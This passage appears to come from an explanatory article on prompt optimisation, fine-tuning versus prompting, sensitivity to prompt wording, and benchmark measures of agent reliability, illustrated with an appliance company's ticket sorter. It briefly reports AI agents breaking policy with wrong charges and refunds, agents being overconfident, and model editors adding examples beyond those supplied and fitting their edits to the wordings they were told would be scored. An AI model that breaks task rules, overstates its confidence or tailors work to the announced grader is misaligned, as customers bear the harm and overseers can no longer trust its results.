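*Beyond the Answer* (2026) tested GEPA on DeepSeek-V3.2. GEPA's prompt scored 100% on algebra and 94.4% on GPQA, while a hand-written prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning scored 97.2% and 91.7%. The percentages imply tests of 36 questions, so GEPA's prompt led by one question on each. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, the hand-written prompt did better than the one tuned on DeepSeek.

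Simple prompts can also score as well as optimised ones. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a DSPy optimiser that selects solved examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on school mathematics from 72.9% to 81.1%, but four examples without an optimiser gave 81.4%. On GPQA, GPT-4o scored 50.5% with DSPy and 51.0% with a plain request to reason step by step. The researchers' own optimiser, P3, reached 57.1%.

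*Influence of Prompt Engineering on Small Language Models for Guarded Query Routing* (2026) tests a task closer to the ticket sorter's, since its models decide where to send a query. GEPA did not give the best result for any of the seven models. Mistral 7B scored 90.9 with solved examples that DSPy had chosen and 82.9 after GEPA revised the prompt. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* found that, on recent models, MIPROv2 lowered accuracy more often than it raised it.

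Strong models can still gain a lot on some tasks. In *FLARE* (2026), GEPA raised GPT-5-Chat's score at labelling emotions in text from 34.2% to 44.9%, though the standard deviation between runs was 4.7 points. The people who labelled the data decided where annoyance ends and anger begins, so a capable model may still need to learn their conventions from examples.

When an optimiser does help, the elaborate parts of its search may add little. Chen replaced GEPA's written reflection with an APE-style search that only proposes prompts from random examples and keeps the best. On GPT-4.1 mini, both methods raised the average over GEPA's six tasks from 50.2 to 61.1, and the simpler one used 55% fewer runs. The tie depends on a rerun of the simpler method on HoVer, which Chen gave ten times the budget after a weak first result. With the first result, its average would have been 59.6. GEPA also scored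 six points higher on HotpotQA. Chang and Chen (2026), in *Naive Prompt Optimization*, likewise matched or beat GEPA by repeatedly revising a single prompt, and the advantage grew when a stronger model did the revising.

Chen's results also show that the optimiser's own score can be misleading. On IFBench, the prompt that the simpler method chose for GPT-4.1 mini scored 96.7% on the examples used to select it but 51.5% on the test. Part of this gap arises because the chosen prompt scored well partly by luck, but the test also includes kinds of instruction that the training questions lack.

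### What the company still has to do

An optimiser would spare the appliance company's staff from rewording the prompt by hand, and they could run it again whenever the model changed. They would still have to set the labelling rules, label the tickets, keep a held-out set, and choose a metric that covers everything the program needs, including the one-word format.

The search is cheap. Input for GEPA's smallest budget in the table, 1,839 runs, would cost about $18 at Claude Fable 5.2's price if each run used 1,200 tokens. The longer prompts it produces cost more over time. In Chen's tests, GEPA's prompts were about 1,000 to 2,300 tokens long, while the simpler method's stayed under 600. If tuning lengthened the company's input from 200 to 1,200 tokens per ticket, its monthly input bill would rise from $8 to $48.

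Staff should also read the winning prompt before using it. In Gao and colleagues' AIME test, GEPA's prompt contained detailed advice about fixed-length line segments between two axes, which looks like a leftover from one training problem. A ticket prompt could similarly include a rule about one customer's toaster, which someone who handles refunds could spot and delete. Staff would then need to test the edited prompt on the held-out tickets.

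## When does training do better, and does it remove the sensitivity?

The long prompts that optimisers write cost the appliance company money on every ticket. Fine-tuning would put the same information into the weights, so the program could send each ticket with hardly any instructions. GEPA beat one reinforcement learning method, but that result doesn't settle whether a company with a few hundred labelled tickets should put them in a prompt or train on them.

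### Accuracy on familiar inputs

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, blame uneven experiments for years of conflicting answers about whether training or prompting works better. They list a 2022 paper by Liu and others, which favoured fine-tuning, among studies skewed by different model sizes, unequal numbers of examples or large variation between runs. Some studies that favoured prompting had trained their models too briefly, one for only a single pass through the data. They think a 2023 comparison by Mosbach and others came closest to a fair test, but it used scores that mean different things for prompted and trained models.

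Their own test uses invented languages, so no model could have seen the data before. A grammar builds strings of symbols from random rules. For example, one rule produces "3 1" half the time and "1 2 3" the other half. The team gave 18 open models, with 0.5 to 13 billion weights, up to 1,024 strings from a language, either in the prompt or as training data. They measured how reliably each model gave new correct strings a higher probability than incorrect ones, such as strings with a symbol added, deleted or replaced.

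Fine-tuning did better on new strings from the same language, although prompting came close on some models. The fine-tuned models also reached similar levels, whereas the success of prompting depended on the model, its size and even which tokens the language used. This is good evidence about learning an unfamiliar pattern, but weaker evidence about support tickets, which involve concepts a model has already learned, such as refunds.

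Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, compare prompting with training on tasks that do draw on existing knowledge. They gave Qwen2.5 0.5B the same examples either in the prompt or as training data for six tasks, including naming a country's capital, translating a word into French and adding seven to a number. The table gives the average accuracy.

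| Number of examples | Examples in the prompt | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 77.7% | 68.1% | 70.4% |
| 8 | 85.1% | 79.5% | 81.2% |
| 16 | 89.3% | 86.3% | 87.9% |
| 32 | 89.6% | 90.5% | 89.8% |

Prompting did better than training until about 32 examples, when training caught up. This comparison slightly favours training, because the team used 30 more labelled examples to choose the training settings. On the 7-billion-parameter version of the model, with 16 examples and seven tasks that included Pig Latin and counting letters, prompting averaged 84.6% and training with LoRA averaged 76.9%.

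*When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) offers a theoretical reason for the crossover. If all the examples fit in the prompt and the model retains them, fine-tuning can outperform prompting only to the extent that the model fails to use those examples. That fits the table, where going from 16 examples to 32 added 0.3 points for prompting and 4.2 for full fine-tuning. Once there are too many examples to fit, training can also draw on information that the prompt can't hold. But a small set of trainable weights can hold only so much information too, and if that is less than the prompt already provides, more data will never close the gap.

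### Accuracy on new kinds of input

Ghosh and colleagues taught models one invented language and tested them on another. Prompting and fine-tuning did equally well, and both worked only if the new language was close to the old one. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, fine-tuning generalised better than prompting, as Mosbach and others had also found. Ghosh's team suspects that the models had already seen MNLI, and points out that nobody has defined precisely what counts as a new kind of input for that test.

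Broad training can also help with tasks it didn't include. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, trained four base models, which had no instruction tuning, on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others from kinds of task missing from the training data. They scored the answers with Rouge-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the average score across templates, with the worst and best templates' scores in brackets.

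| Model | Untrained, no examples | Untrained, four examples in the prompt | Trained on one template per dataset | Trained on all templates, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.09 (0.03–0.22) | 0.46 (0.30–0.58) | 0.51 (0.31–0.62) | 0.55 (0.41–0.63) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.05 (0.03–0.09) | 0.19 (0.06–0.29) | 0.48 (0.21–0.63) | 0.53 (0.31–0.62) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.06 (0.02–0.14) | 0.38 (0.21–0.48) | 0.64 (0.52–0.73) | 0.64 (0.46–0.72) |
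| Qwen3 8B | 0.43 (0.19–0.64) | 0.66 (0.47–0.77) | 0.63 (0.42–0.75) | 0.67 (0.49–0.77) |

Three of the four models did better after training on other tasks than with four solved examples of the actual task in the prompt. Much of the Llama models' gain came from learning to follow instructions, because before training they largely failed to answer in the required form. Qwen3 8B could already follow instructions, and it did better with four examples than after training on one template. A company that uses an instruction-tuned model is closer to the Qwen case, because the developer has already done the broad training.

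### Cost per call

Suppose a company's instructions and examples add 3,000 tokens to every call, and it makes a million calls. That is 3 billion extra tokens, which would cost $24,000 at Claude Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million. Caching can reduce the bill. The provider stores the results of processing the unchanging start of the prompt, then charges less to reuse them. If $N$ is the number of tokens, $p$ the normal price, $h$ the share that comes from the cache and $r$ the cached price as a fraction of the normal one, the cost is

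$$Np\,[\,hr + (1-h)\,]$$

In Skianis and Likas's experiments, which involved long sessions with frontier models, 81% to 98% of the input came from the cache. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the million calls would cost from $6,500 at 81% to $2,800 at 98%, plus any charge for storing the text.

A training run can be much cheaper. For *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis behind much of the work with Štefánik, Sadrieh (2026) trained models with 8 billion weights in six to ten hours on four H100 processors. At an assumed $3 per processor-hour, one run would cost $72 to $120. Finding good settings costs more, since the whole project took 3,000 processor-hours, or $9,000 at the same rate.

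Running the trained model would add about $2,200 a month for one processor rented around the clock. If the million calls all arrived in one month and one processor could handle them, training would be far cheaper than the uncached prompt and slightly cheaper than the best-cached one. Training breaks even with the uncached prompt at about 92,000 calls a month.

The appliance company is far short of that. Its 5,000 monthly tickets would use 15 million extra tokens, which cost $120, and it would take nearly 17 years to reach a million calls. The calculation also compares a small open model with one of the strongest available, so the cheaper option may make more mistakes. The figures would also change with a provider that trains and hosts models for its customers, because there would be no need to rent a whole processor.

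### Damage to other abilities

Training can also cause catastrophic forgetting, which prompting avoids. After Skianis and Likas fully fine-tuned the small Qwen model on one of their six tasks, its accuracy on the other five, with solved examples in the prompt, fell by an average of 11 points, compared with 13 when they used LoRA.

A general test could easily miss this. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the original model scored 66.5%, compared with 66.9% after full fine-tuning and 63.6% after LoRA. A company that plans to use one model for several jobs should therefore test it on each one.

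Training on tasks one after another did more harm. The team taught the model to translate English words into French, then to add seven to a number. Accuracy on translation fell from 78.3% to 0.8% with full fine-tuning, and from 69.0% to 11.6% with LoRA. When the second round of training included the translation examples, accuracy stayed at 64.3% with full fine-tuning and 72.9% with LoRA. The test was harsh because both tasks used the same template, and only the input showed which one the model should do. The team also tried each pair of tasks only once. With LoRA, engineers can avoid the problem by keeping its matrices separate from the original weights, so that the program loads them for support tickets and leaves them out for everything else.

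### Teaching a model to ignore the wording

Fine-tuning on one template can make a model heavily dependent on it. Skianis and Likas trained their models on prompts of the form "Input: … Output:", then tried five other wordings, such as "Question: … Answer:". The fine-tuned models averaged 86% to 88% with the original wording but scored between 17% and 30% with the others. The model without fine-tuning scored 80% with 16 examples in its prompt. Those examples also used the new wording, so they demonstrated how to respond to it, whereas the fine-tuned models had no examples.

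One remedy for sensitivity to wording is to train on many phrasings. Each labelled ticket appears under several templates with the same correct answer, so no single layout predicts the answer. In Sadrieh's experiments, going from one template per dataset to all of them raised the score on the worst template from 0.27 to 0.38 for Llama 3.2 1B and from 0.38 to 0.45 for Qwen3 0.6B. On tasks the models had trained on, the first few extra templates brought most of the benefit.

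Two other methods change the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. A consistency loss adds a penalty when two phrasings of one input lead to different answer probabilities. If $p$ and $q$ are the two sets of probabilities and $m$ is their average, the penalty is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_c p_c\ln\frac{p_c}{m_c}+\tfrac12\sum_c q_c\ln\frac{q_c}{m_c}$$

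Suppose one template gives "refund" a probability of 0.9 and "fault" 0.1, while another gives each 0.5. The penalty is 0.10, and it falls to zero when the two templates give the same probabilities. Training still needs the ordinary loss, because the templates can agree on a wrong answer.

A contrastive loss works on the hidden states instead. It rewards the model for giving one ticket similar internal states under two templates, and different tickets different states:

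$$-\ln\frac{e^{s_+/\tau}}{e^{s_+/\tau}+\sum_k e^{s_k/\tau}}$$

Here $s_+$ is the similarity between the two versions of one ticket, each $s_k$ is its similarity to a different ticket, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss responds. With $\tau$ at 0.05, the loss is 0.24 when the matching version has a similarity of 0.9 and two other tickets have 0.8. It rises to 2.76 if those values are swapped. One of the other tickets uses the same template as the original, so the model can't minimise the loss by grouping prompts by layout. The loss directly targets the drift between equivalent prompts that Liu and Chu measured.

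Sadrieh and Štefánik tested a version of each, called PPCL and CoIN, and neither reliably beat simply training on many templates. On both Llama models, PPCL made the answer probabilities agree more closely on familiar tasks, but the advantage disappeared on new ones. CoIN's training applied the loss to hidden states that included the correct answer. It separated different inputs well there, but much less well in hidden states computed from the prompt alone. Sadrieh then moved the loss to the end of the prompt, which improved the separation there but not robustness, so well-organised hidden states may accompany robustness without causing it.

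No method came close to removing the sensitivity. Sadrieh and Štefánik report that the gap between the best and worst templates remained at 40% to 57% of the average score. On Llama 3.1 8B, shuffling all the templates together even lowered the worst score, from 0.52 to 0.46. For arranging the training data, the thesis favours shuffling templates together, while the later paper favours using one template for each update. Since the models and datasets are nearly the same, the arrangement probably matters less than having several templates.

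Smaller changes of layout gave a similar result. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) compared ways to reduce sensitivity to capital letters, separators and spaces, mostly on 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks. Training LoRA matrices on varied formats raised accuracy but not robustness. Batch calibration, which corrects a model's bias towards particular answers without training, improved both, although it did badly when some answers were much more common than others. On stronger commercial models, majority voting across several formats reduced the spread on 19 of 20 tasks. Voting multiplies the number of calls but needs no access to the weights.

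### When phrasings pull the weights in opposite directions

Sadrieh's thesis asks why training on many templates leaves so much variation. For each dataset, it compares two gaps. One is the gap between the average scores of the best and worst templates. The other is the gap between the best and worst templates on each individual example, averaged over the examples. The interaction fraction is

$$1-\frac{\text{gap between template averages}}{\text{average gap on individual examples}}$$

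It is 0 if the same templates are best and worst for every example. It is 1 in the earlier table with four questions and four phrasings, because every phrasing scored 50% while two questions changed from right to wrong.

The fraction averaged 54% across the four models and 11 test datasets. So more than half of the per-example variability came from particular pairings of phrasing and example, which a ranking of templates would not show. The fraction compares extremes, so it is not a share of the variance. It exceeded 70% on ANLI, another test of whether one sentence follows from another, but was only 15% on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test on which a few templates did badly almost everywhere.

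Sadrieh then looked at the gradients, which determine the direction in which training moves each weight. On Llama 3.2 1B, at least two templates had gradients with opposite signs for 57% of the weights, and averaging the templates' gradients lost about a fifth of their length. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gradients conflicted in this way for 63% of the trainable weights.

The gradients from the five templates agreed far more than chance would produce, even though at least two had opposite signs on 57% of the weights. With random signs, that figure would be 94%. The gradients' average cosine similarity was 0.54, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Some disagreement is expected when templates share a task but differ in wording, and its existence doesn't show that it causes the sensitivity.

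Changing how the gradients combine is a better test. Sadrieh's method, Prompt-TIES, works in three steps:

1. For each template, set the smallest 20% of the gradient's entries to zero.
2. For each weight, add up what remains and note whether the total is positive or negative.
3. Average only the entries with that sign, and ignore the rest.

If five templates give one weight the values 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, −0.2 and −0.1, the ordinary average is 0.18. If no values were trimmed, Prompt-TIES uses 0.4, the average of the three positive ones. The Prompt-DARE variant drops values at random in the first step and enlarges the rest to compensate.

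The table compares Prompt-TIES with ordinary training on shuffled templates. The variance is calculated across templates for each example, then averaged over the examples the model could solve under at least one template.

| Model | Weights trained | Average score, shuffled | Average score, Prompt-TIES | Variance, shuffled | Variance, Prompt-TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | All | 0.522 | 0.500 | 0.114 | 0.067 |
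| Qwen3 0.6B | All | 0.548 | 0.541 | 0.124 | 0.056 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LoRA | 0.658 | 0.643 | 0.031 | 0.026 |
| Qwen3 8B | LoRA | 0.599 | 0.550 | 0.033 | 0.034 |

Merging roughly halved the variance on the two fully fine-tuned models and slightly lowered their accuracy. It had little effect on the larger models, and on Qwen3 8B it lowered the average by five points. Sadrieh suggests that the LoRA matrices for different templates don't share a coordinate system, so combining them weight by weight makes less sense.

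Even on the small models, the benefit depends on how answers are scored. When Sadrieh compared the probabilities of the answer options instead of scoring generated text, Prompt-TIES lowered the variance only from 0.165 to 0.151 on Llama 3.2 1B and from 0.064 to 0.063 on Qwen3 0.6B. Sadrieh reasonably prefers generated text, because a deployed model has to produce an answer without a list of options to rank. But the contrast between the two scoring methods suggests that merging may have steadied the form of the answers more than the model's choice between them. More consistent answers also aren't always right. In four of six examples with highly variable answers, Prompt-TIES made the model give the same answer under every template, but one of those four answers was wrong.

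### Turning a prompt into a weight change

Other methods start with a working prompt and try to reproduce its effect in the model's weights. The best established, context distillation, trains a model to match, without the prompt, the probabilities it produces with the prompt. In Skianis and Likas's word tasks, it reached 88.0%, close to the 89.3% achieved with 16 examples in the prompt.

Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, calculate the change without ordinary training. They run the model on the same inputs with and without an instruction, and record how the instruction changes the output of each attention step. If $a_i$ and $a_i'$ are the outputs for input $i$ without and with the instruction, the average change is

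$$\delta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i'-a_i)$$

The method adds $\delta$ to the network as a fixed correction and uses least squares to find a matching change to a weight matrix. On Gemma 3 1B, the edited model scored 100% at adding and multiplying numbers without an instruction, the same as the original model with an instruction. In the same comparison, the score for French-to-English translation fell from 97.4% to 92.7%, and the score for naming capitals fell from 79.0% to 47.6%. The method could also store a made-up dictionary. The edited model recalled 91% of 32 entries, but recall dropped sharply when the question used a different template from the one used to make the edit.

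Skianis and Likas had frontier models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, edit a smaller model's weights. Each editor received the weights, 16 solved examples and a tool for running code. It could change any weight, but it could not use gradients and could run the smaller model only 50 times. In most attempts, the editor measured how the examples shifted the smaller model's hidden state and wrote that shift into the weights.

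The most striking test used GSM8K's school mathematics problems and Qwen2.5 1.5B:

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model, problem only | 40.8% |
| Original model, told to think step by step | 59.0% |
| Edited model, problem only | 59.1% |
| Original model, 16 worked solutions in the prompt | 67.4% |

The edit closed 69% of the gap between the bare prompt and the full set of worked solutions. It probably worked by making the model reason before answering, since nearly all of the edited model's outputs contained reasoning and adding "Let's think step by step" brought no further gain. The edit did not capture whatever else the worked solutions contributed. The averages come from four runs with 200 test problems each, so differences of a point or two mean little.

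The method's limits are clearer on the word tasks. In the runs that finished, the editors averaged 88% to 93%, level with or slightly above fine-tuning, but many had added examples of their own. When the team restricted them to the 16 supplied examples, Gemini 4 Argon reached 85.8% and GPT-6 Astra 81.0%, compared with 86.5% to 88.2% for fine-tuning.

The edits also depended on the template's wording. On the five unfamiliar wordings, the edited models scored 5% to 7%, even lower than the fine-tuned ones. When the team told GPT-6 Astra that it would be scored on four wordings, its edits averaged 78% on those four but only 21% on the other five. Editing, like training on many phrasings, mainly helps with the phrasings included in the process.

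### Choosing between them

A prompt is still the better choice for the appliance company, which has few labelled tickets, a small bill and a refund rule that may change. The company's own program always uses the same template, so it has little need for a model that accepts any template. The customers' writing does vary, but Sadrieh's training data covered only paraphrases and changes of structure, not typing errors.

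Training is attractive for a business that handles hundreds of thousands of similar requests a month, has thousands of labelled examples and rarely changes its rules. It makes most sense when the prompt would be long or the examples no longer fit in it. Such a business should train on several prompt templates if the wording might change, and check afterwards that the model still does its other tasks well.

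Combining training and prompting suits a stable task with details that keep changing. The business could train the model on its categories and output format, then put this month's product recalls in the prompt. It would have to include similar material in the training prompts, because training and prompting don't automatically work together. Adding one solved example to the prompt lowered the accuracy of Skianis and Likas's edited models by 5 to 18 points, because the edits were made for prompts without examples.

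The choice of examples during that training also matters. *Contrast Matters* (2026) reports tests of four open models on translation, database queries and similar tasks. Models trained with randomly chosen examples in their prompts gained little when a closely related example was available later. Models trained only with similar examples tended to copy the examples' answers and did worse on inputs with no close match. Mixing similar and dissimilar examples avoided both problems. A ticket sorter trained this way could learn from an old blender complaint without giving every new blender complaint the same label.

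## Why can a model with a high average score still be unreliable?

Whether the appliance company prompts its model or trains it, it will probably judge the result by the average share of answers that are right. Very different models can have the same average. Suppose three models each attempt a set of tasks many times and succeed 90% of the time overall:

| How the model succeeds | Average | Chance of eight successes in eight attempts at one task |
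|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time on every task | 90% | 43% |
| Always on half the tasks, 80% of the time on the rest | 90% | 58% |
| Always on nine tasks in ten, never on the tenth | 90% | 90% |

The first result is $0.9^8$, and the second is the average of 1 and $0.8^8$. In general, if a model succeeds on task $t$ with probability $p_t$, its chance of succeeding $k$ times in a row is the average of $p_t^k$ over all tasks. If the average success rate is $\mu$, this chance ranges from $\mu^k$, when $p_t$ is the same for every task, to $\mu$, when the model always solves some tasks and never solves the others.

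If each customer sends one ticket, all three models mislabel about 500 of the company's 5,000 monthly tickets. But the third model's errors are easier to handle. If it always fails on tickets that mention two products, the company can send those tickets to staff. The first model's errors could occur on any ticket, and a correct label today doesn't show that the model will label a similar ticket correctly tomorrow.

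### From τ-bench to current models

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) named this chance of repeated success pass^k. It tests agents, which are models that work through several steps and use tools such as a customer database. The agent has to follow a shop's or an airline's written policy while helping a customer, played by GPT-4. It succeeds if the database ends up in the one correct state and the agent's replies contain the information the customer needed.

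If an agent attempts task $t$ a total of $n$ times and succeeds $c_t$ times, the estimate over $T$ tasks is

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \binom{c_t}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

Pass^k is the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain only successes. For example, if a model succeeds in three of four attempts at a task, three of the six possible pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 for that task is 0.5. The similar-looking pass@k is the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts, so it rises as $k$ increases, while pass^k falls.

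GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of attempts at the 115 shop tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of solving a task on all eight attempts, was about 25%. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every task, pass^8 would have been only 2%, so GPT-4o must have solved some tasks nearly every time.

Those figures are more than two years old. Later versions of the benchmark have added banking tasks and spoken conversations, according to *SEATauBench* (2026), which also divides pass^k by average success to measure how much of a model's success survives repetition. Three other benchmarks have applied pass^k to recent models:

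- Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave agents 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each one 20 times.
- Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *FinancialAuditBench*, had agents fill in 45 audit spreadsheets from a company's records, eight times each.
- *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) ran 555 tasks in customer-management software three times each.

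| Test | Model | Attempts ($k$) | Average success | pass^k | pass^k divided by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues, shop tasks | GPT-4o | 8 | 61% | 25% | 0.41 |
| Huang and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5 | 8 | 69.2% | 44.4% | 0.64 |
| Huang and colleagues | Claude Fable 5.1 | 8 | 65.8% | 31.1% | 0.47 |
| Li and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | 20 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 0.71 |
| Li and colleagues | Kimi-K3 | 20 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 0.31 |
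| *CRM-Agent-Bench* | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3 | 85.5% | 78.2% | 0.91 |
| *CRM-Agent-Bench* | Claude Opus 5 | 3 | 83.3% | 73.5% | 0.88 |

The ratios are comparable only within one test, because the tasks and number of attempts differ between tests. Even within a test, models with similar average scores can differ widely in reliability. In the audit test, Claude Fable 5.1 trailed Claude Opus 5.5 by about three points in average success but by 13 points on pass^8.

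Brittlebench's variance split helps explain such differences. Li and colleagues' standard errors imply that about 83% of the variance in Claude Opus 5's results came from differences between tasks, compared with about half for Kimi-K3. Claude Opus 5 therefore tended to solve a task nearly always or hardly ever, while Kimi-K3 solved many tasks only some of the time. For GPT-6 Astra, which ranked only fifth on average success among the models the team hadn't trained, the share was 86%.

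Forecasts based on average success also hide differences in reliability. The research organisation METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) points out that this estimate can't distinguish a model with a steady method from one that does well on some runs and fails badly on others.

### Long tasks, checks and retries

Suppose the appliance company replaces its ticket sorter with an agent that also issues refunds. Each refund takes ten steps, such as finding the order, checking the warranty and calculating the amount. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and the steps are independent, all ten succeed with probability $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%.

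In the audit test, each spreadsheet had to pass about ten checks, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 95.8% of them. If the checks were independent, it would have passed all ten on 65% of spreadsheets, and it actually did so on 69%. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, which passed 87.9% of the checks, the prediction and the result were both about 27%. The close match doesn't prove that the errors were independent, since the number of checks varied and some spreadsheets were harder than others.

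When steps don't fail independently, the whole task can succeed more or less often than multiplying their success rates would suggest. If the agent's only mistake is to open the wrong order, all ten steps fail together, so each step and the whole task could both succeed 95% of the time. But an early mistake may also make later steps more likely to fail, so testing steps separately can overestimate how often the whole task succeeds. An agent may also notice and correct an error, so that one failed step doesn't ruin the result.

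Checking each step can help a great deal. Suppose the company's software detects every failed step and lets the agent retry it once, with the same 95% chance of success. Each step then succeeds 99.75% of the time, and all ten succeed 98% of the time. If the software detects only 80% of failures, all ten steps succeed 89% of the time. If it detects every failure, but half of the failures recur on every attempt and the other half always succeed on the retry, all ten succeed 78% of the time.

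*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) ran agents three times on analytical tasks that require a decision about how to proceed. In one category, 11 of 13 agents had no task on which they got every decision right in all three attempts. The failures tended to recur, so trying again is a poor remedy for them.

Retries also require some way to recognise success. Qwen3.8 27B solved 89% of the tasks in the test by Li and colleagues at least once in 20 attempts, but only 11% every time. With a perfect checker and the ability to undo failed attempts, a company could complete that 89% by retrying. But many of the failed attempts ended normally after the agent had made valid changes to the database, so the company couldn't rely on error messages to find them. Retrying a refund could also pay the customer twice.

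### Why answers vary at temperature zero

When Wharton asked GPT-4o the same questions repeatedly, its answers varied even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab traced such variation to rounding and to the way servers group requests, and found a way to prevent it.

Rounding can make a sum depend on the order in which a computer adds the numbers. If a computer kept only three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 would give 100, because each 0.4 disappears in rounding, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) would give 101. The lab found that a server given exactly the same set of requests produces exactly the same answers. This is evidence against the common assumption that a model's answers vary because parallel processors finish their parts of a sum in an unpredictable order.

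The order of addition depends on how the software divides the work. When a group contains many requests, each processor core can add up a whole sum by itself. When it contains few, this would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and combines the parts.

The lab wrote replacement routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the group. The prompt that had produced 80 different outputs in 1,000 runs then produced the same output every time. In a separate speed test on a small model, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26, though the lab attributes much of the delay to software it hadn't yet optimised.

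Removing this variation would make pass^k equal to average success for any fixed set of single prompts, but it wouldn't make the ticket sorter reliable, because customers don't send identical tickets.

Agents have further sources of variation, such as web pages that change and tools that respond at different speeds. *ComponentBench* (2026) had GPT-5 mini operate web pages from screenshots alone. The model succeeded on 52.5% of 278 tasks in each of two runs, but about 48 tasks (17.3%) succeeded in one run and failed in the other.

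A model's consistency can also depend on the interface used to reach it. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) measured how well repeated runs agreed on short test questions, both through the programming interface (API) and in the chat window. For GPT-5.4 with reasoning, agreement on a test of everyday pronoun puzzles was 95.9% through the API and 77.5% in the chat window. For Claude Opus on school science questions, it was 100% in both. A company that tests a model through the API may therefore overestimate how consistent it will be for staff who use the chat window.

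### Four dimensions of reliability

pass^k measures only repeated success. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, drew on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries for a broader definition with four dimensions. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The newest were Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

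The team used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. They ran every task five times, at temperature zero where the model supported it.

| Dimension | What the team measured | How it changed in newer models |
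|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether outcomes, actions and costs repeat across runs | Outcomes became little more consistent; agents chose similar actions but in varying order |
| Robustness | Accuracy after rephrasing, tool failures and changes of data format | Most models already coped with failures and formats; modest gains on rephrasing |
| Predictability | Whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, and whether it is higher on tasks the agent gets right | The match improved clearly; picking out likely failures improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
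| Safety | How often agents break rules, and how serious the harm is | Far fewer violations; wrong charges and refunds remained the most common |

An agent can meet one part of predictability without the other. If it is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence, its confidence matches its success rate but doesn't help staff choose which answers to check. On τ-bench, every model was still overconfident, and only the newer Claude models had improved, though only modestly.

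Overall reliability improved only slightly over the two years, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, but their reliability rose less than their accuracy. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

### What the consistency score rewards

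The scores need careful reading. If $\hat p_t$ is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds on task $t$, outcome consistency is

$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (2\hat p_t - 1)^2$$

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and close to 0 if the agent succeeds about half the time. Four successes in five runs give 0.36. With five runs the score tends to be somewhat too high, since an agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would average 0.2.

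An agent that always fails a task counts as fully consistent on it, so the consistency score can fall when an agent becomes more useful. Suppose an old agent always solves half its tasks and never solves the rest. Its consistency is 1 and its pass^8 is 50%. A new agent always solves the same half and solves each of the other tasks 90% of the time. Its consistency is only 0.82, but its pass^8 is 72%. Newer agents may therefore solve more tasks repeatedly than older ones even if consistency scores stay flat.

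Rabanser and colleagues designed the score this way to separate reliability from ability, and it does. But it doesn't measure how much work an agent can finish dependably, which a company may want to know. The overall reliability score is an even less direct guide to that. It averages consistency, robustness and predictability, and outcomes make up only a third of consistency, so they determine one ninth of the total. An agent that reaches the right result by a different route each time scores lower, which matters to an auditor but perhaps not to a customer. The overall score also excludes safety, because an average could hide rare but severe harm.

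### Which changes hurt most

For robustness, the team compared accuracy under altered conditions with accuracy under normal ones. The formula for rephrased instructions is

$$R_{\text{prompt}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy on paraphrases}}{\text{accuracy on original instructions}},\, 1\right)$$

Rephrasing hurt performance the most. Most of the leading models handled it on τ-bench, but several lost considerable accuracy on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's limited set of tools keeps a slight misreading from doing much harm, whereas on GAIA it can lead an agent to run an entirely different web search.

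GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases to resemble hurried typing, with abbreviations, sentence fragments and minor typos. Brittlebench found that typos hurt recent models' performance much more than tidy paraphrases do, so some of the loss may come from messy text rather than different wording. Some paraphrases also weren't equivalent to the original questions. One published example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and a paraphrase reveals that the city is Paris.

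It is also harder to conclude that agents handle tool failures well. The test software triggered a fault on 20% of calls, but then tried up to three times to recover, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. According to the published procedure, all three attempts would fail about one time in ten, so only about 2% of calls would end in an error. A test in which more calls ended in errors might have shown a larger effect.

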